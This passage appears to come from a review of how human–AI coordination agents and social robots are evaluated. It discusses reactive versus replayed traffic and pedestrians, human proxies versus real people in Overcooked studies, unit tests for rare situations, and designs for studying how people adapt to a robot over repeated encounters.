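Switching from replay to the rule made little difference for the three planners in the standard scenes. It mattered more for planners that had learned by imitating recorded drivers. *CaRL* reports that these scored 85 to 90 under replay but had difficulty adjusting to reactive traffic. In the hard scenes, replacing one kind of reactive traffic with another reversed the two planners' ranking, so a good score in "reactive" traffic is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was used.

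Peng and colleagues have evidence that their traffic is more realistic than the rule's. Their traffic scored 0.987 on a measure of how varied the cars' paths are, compared with 0.988 for the recordings and 0.841 for the rule. But the recordings can't show how real drivers would respond to PDM-Closed or PlanTF.

Reactive pedestrians have a similar problem. *FLUX* (2026) criticises navigation benchmarks whose pedestrians follow the ORCA rule, because the rule assumes perfect cooperation and makes crowds look unnaturally coordinated.

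Some evidence also suggests that replay is good enough for training. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) compared robots trained with replayed pedestrians to robots trained with two kinds of reactive pedestrians, using 2,155 episodes from videos not used in training. The robot trained on replay performed well with all three kinds of pedestrian. This may be because replayed pedestrians never make room for the robot, so it learns to keep out of everyone's way, as Santjoko and colleagues' cautious policy did, with longer paths as a result. One of the two reactive models also pulled pedestrians back towards their recorded paths, so they may not have behaved very differently from the recordings. None of the pedestrians learned about the robot from one episode to the next.

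### Do human proxies rank agents as people do?

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested seven training methods in Overcooked with human proxies made by behaviour cloning and with 40 people. Their own method, which varies the training partners by penalizing them for entering certain states, came first in all five kitchens, whether the partners were proxies or people. Zhang and colleagues also found that the method that did best with proxies did best with people.

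It is less clear that stand-ins get the rest of the order right. Kang and colleagues published the average number of soups that teams with a person delivered per game, for six of the methods. These can be compared with the agents' average scores in cross-play, where each agent played with agents from other training runs of the same method:

| Training method | Cross-play score | Soups per game with people |
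|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T (partners act partly at random) | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP (rewards variety among partners) | 108 | 2.1 |

Below first place, the two rankings have little in common. E3T and MEP took the last two places in cross-play but came second and third with people. One easy kitchen strongly affects the cross-play averages. Without it, self-play falls to last place, but fictitious co-play and GAMMA still rank above E3T and MEP.

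Proxies can also rank agents in the wrong order. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested four agents with a learned proxy and with people in two kitchens, one where each player could make soup alone and one where they had to work together.

| Agent | Cooperation optional: proxy | Cooperation optional: people | Cooperation required: proxy | Cooperation required: people |
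|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP (partners with their own preferences) | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| Fictitious co-play | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

When cooperation was optional, COLE tied for last when paired with the proxy but ranked first with people. An engineer who used the proxy to eliminate the two weakest agents would have discarded the one that did best with people. When cooperation was required, the two rankings were more similar. The final study had only 31 participants, so small differences, such as that between 57 and 61, may be due to chance.

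Proxies have little data to learn from. Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs to five recorded games per kitchen, and to only three in Forced Coordination. People in Carroll and colleagues' experiment learned to work around an agent, which a proxy with fixed parameters can't do. Published results may also overstate how often tests with proxies and tests with people pick the same winner, because a new method that won with proxies and lost with people would be harder to publish.

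### Partners with human limits

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) built simulated partners from measurements of human perception and reaction times instead of recordings of the task. In its spacecraft-landing game, the agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can take over.

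Each simulated partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average. It takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then 120 to 150 before it can start a new action. It misses small changes in speed and tilt. These limits differ from partner to partner, and the delays vary from one action to the next.

The researchers checked the partners against 20 people who played alone, using 22 features such as how long they held each key. They measured the gap between two groups, $X$ and $Y$, by their *energy distance*:

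$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

$X'$ and $Y'$ are further random draws from the same two groups. The first term is twice the average difference between the groups, and the other two subtract the average difference within each group. If two people press a key 1 and 3 times a second, and two agents press it 5 and 7 times, the distance is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6.

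The constrained partners were more human-like than ordinary agents, with a distance of 4.12 from the people compared with 7.41. They were still easy to tell from people, since random halves of the human group were typically only 1.19 apart. They pressed the side thrusters 1.62 times a second, compared with 0.94 for people and 6.12 for ordinary agents. But they corrected a tilt faster than people, in 131 milliseconds rather than 286.

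In cross-play with partners new to both, the agent trained with more human-like, constrained partners did about as well as one trained by fictitious co-play. It may still do better with people, but Simmons and colleagues had not yet tested this. They planned to have 100 people play with four kinds of agent and check whether cross-play ranks the agents in the same order as people do.

### Testing rare situations on purpose

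Even a live study can miss important failures. Suppose the person walks away from the keyboard in one game in 500. A study of 60 games has only an 11% chance of including such a case, but a service with 5,000 encounters a day would have about ten.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore borrowed *unit testing* from software engineering, where programmers write down an unusual input and the correct result. They put Overcooked agents into situations with an obvious right action and counted how often the agents took it within a time limit. The tests cover three kinds of difficulty:

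- **Unusual states.** A finished soup is standing on a counter, for example, and the agent should deliver it.
- **Unusual partners.** The partner insists on walking through the spot where the agent is standing, and the agent should move.
- **Partners the agent can recognise only from memory.** The partner has stopped playing, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner scored 86% on unusual states and 95% on unusual partners, so high scores were possible. The planner also scored 75% on the memory tests with essentially no memory, so passing them is weak evidence that an agent remembers its partner.

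The agents' test results often didn't match their average scores. When Knott and colleagues began training games from varied situations taken from recordings of people, the agents generally passed more tests, but their average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. An engineer who looked only at the average would have rejected a change that made the agents more robust.

These tests cover a partner who behaves oddly within one game, but not one whose habits have changed. A doorway test for adaptation could start the robot and the worker in the same positions twice, once after she has stepped aside for the last ten days and once after she has kept walking for the last ten days. A robot that accounts for her habits should be more ready to stop in the second case.

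### Who did the adapting?

A team can score well because the person works around the robot. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports an Overcooked study in which the score of human–AI teams stayed flat but the division of work varied. People tended to take over delivering the soup and leave the onions to the AI, which the score alone would not have shown.

*Who is Helping Whom?* measures cooperation by counting *interdependencies*, in which one player's action makes another's possible. Let $\text{add}(a)$ be the facts that an action makes true and $\text{pre}(a)$ the facts it requires. Player $j$'s action at time $t$ and player $i$'s action $k$ steps later are interdependent if

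$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k})$$

If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, that is one interdependency. It is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks did not just pass it back and forth.

Where cooperation was optional, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to start such an exchange, and the number of constructive interdependencies correlated only weakly with the score (0.19). Where cooperation was required, the correlation was 0.81, which is to be expected because nobody can make soup in that kitchen without a handover.

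The number of constructive interdependencies still doesn't show whether the person or the robot adapted. If a person notices that the robot collects onions only from one spot and starts leaving them there, the number rises even though the robot has done nothing new.

A formula that Zhang and colleagues used for their agent can help. They compared what the agent did in the same situation $s$ with partners at different stages of training, $z$:

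$$I = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

$|Z|$ is the number of stages, and $\bar\pi$ is the agent's average behaviour over them. The result is zero if the agent treats all partners alike. Small samples can produce a positive result by chance, so the researchers also computed it with the partners' labels shuffled. The results with the real labels were significantly higher in all five kitchens.

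The same calculation would work for both the person and the robot, with $z$ marking whether a meeting is early or late. Suppose the worker steps aside at the doorway 80% of the time in the first week and 20% in the third, while the robot goes first 50% and then 60% of the time. The calculation gives 0.28 bits for her and 0.007 for the robot, so nearly all of the change was hers. For changes within one encounter, the minimal predicted distance can show each side's share of the avoidance, as in Goyal and colleagues' corridor.

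### Designing a study of adaptation

To observe habits, researchers have to follow the same people over enough encounters for their behaviour to level off, preferably on different days. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed that compares eight controllers on the same physical robot, supports repeated trials in standard situations. Repetition makes the comparison more reliable, but researchers studying adaptation also need to know how many times each person had encountered the robot before each trial.

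The robot's policy should change partway through, with a comparison group for whom it stays the same. Let policy A always wait at the doorway and policy B sometimes go first. One group meets A for 20 encounters and then B, and another meets B throughout. If $Y$ is the share of people who step aside just after the change, the effect of the old habit is

$$\Delta = Y_{AB} - Y_{BB}$$

If 30% of the group used to A step aside and 70% of the other group do, the difference is −40 percentage points. If people were only reacting, there would be no difference, because both groups now face the same robot. Further encounters would show how quickly the habit fades. Two more groups, one that goes from B to A and one that stays with A, would show whether people lose caution faster than they regain it.

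When each person meets several robots, researchers should randomise the order. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the robots, but habits from one robot still carry over to the next. A study of adaptation should measure that carry-over, not just average over it. It should also include both newcomers and people who already know the robot, since a building usually contains both.

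A test should measure trust and effort as well as speed and success. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with a talking robot that either offered help and encouragement or mostly just answered questions. People trusted the robot more when it offered help and encouragement, although they solved the puzzles about equally well either way. To measure effort at a doorway, researchers could count how often people wait, step aside or turn back.

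Recent studies meet only some of these requirements:

| Study | Time with each robot or agent | Policy change with a comparison group | Order or assignment | Measures besides task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One short game | No | Random order | Frustration, enjoyment, perceived adaptation |
| Kang and colleagues | Five one-minute games, each in a different kitchen | No | Balanced order | Collisions, how smooth the teamwork felt |
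| Heron and Lau | One session of about 25 minutes | No | One robot per person, not fully randomised | Trust |
| Simmons and colleagues (planned) | 20 games of about 10 seconds | No | Random order | Preference, perceived adaptation, ease |

The planned study comes closest, because people will play 20 games in a row with each kind of agent. But its main analysis uses each person's average over those games, so someone who improves steadily could get the same result as someone who never changes. Analysing the games one by one would show the difference and need no new data.

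Changing a robot's policy also raises a safety problem, because people who have learned that the robot always stops are the most likely to walk in front of it when it no longer does. Researchers could run the robot very slowly when they make the change, although people may then be bolder than usual.
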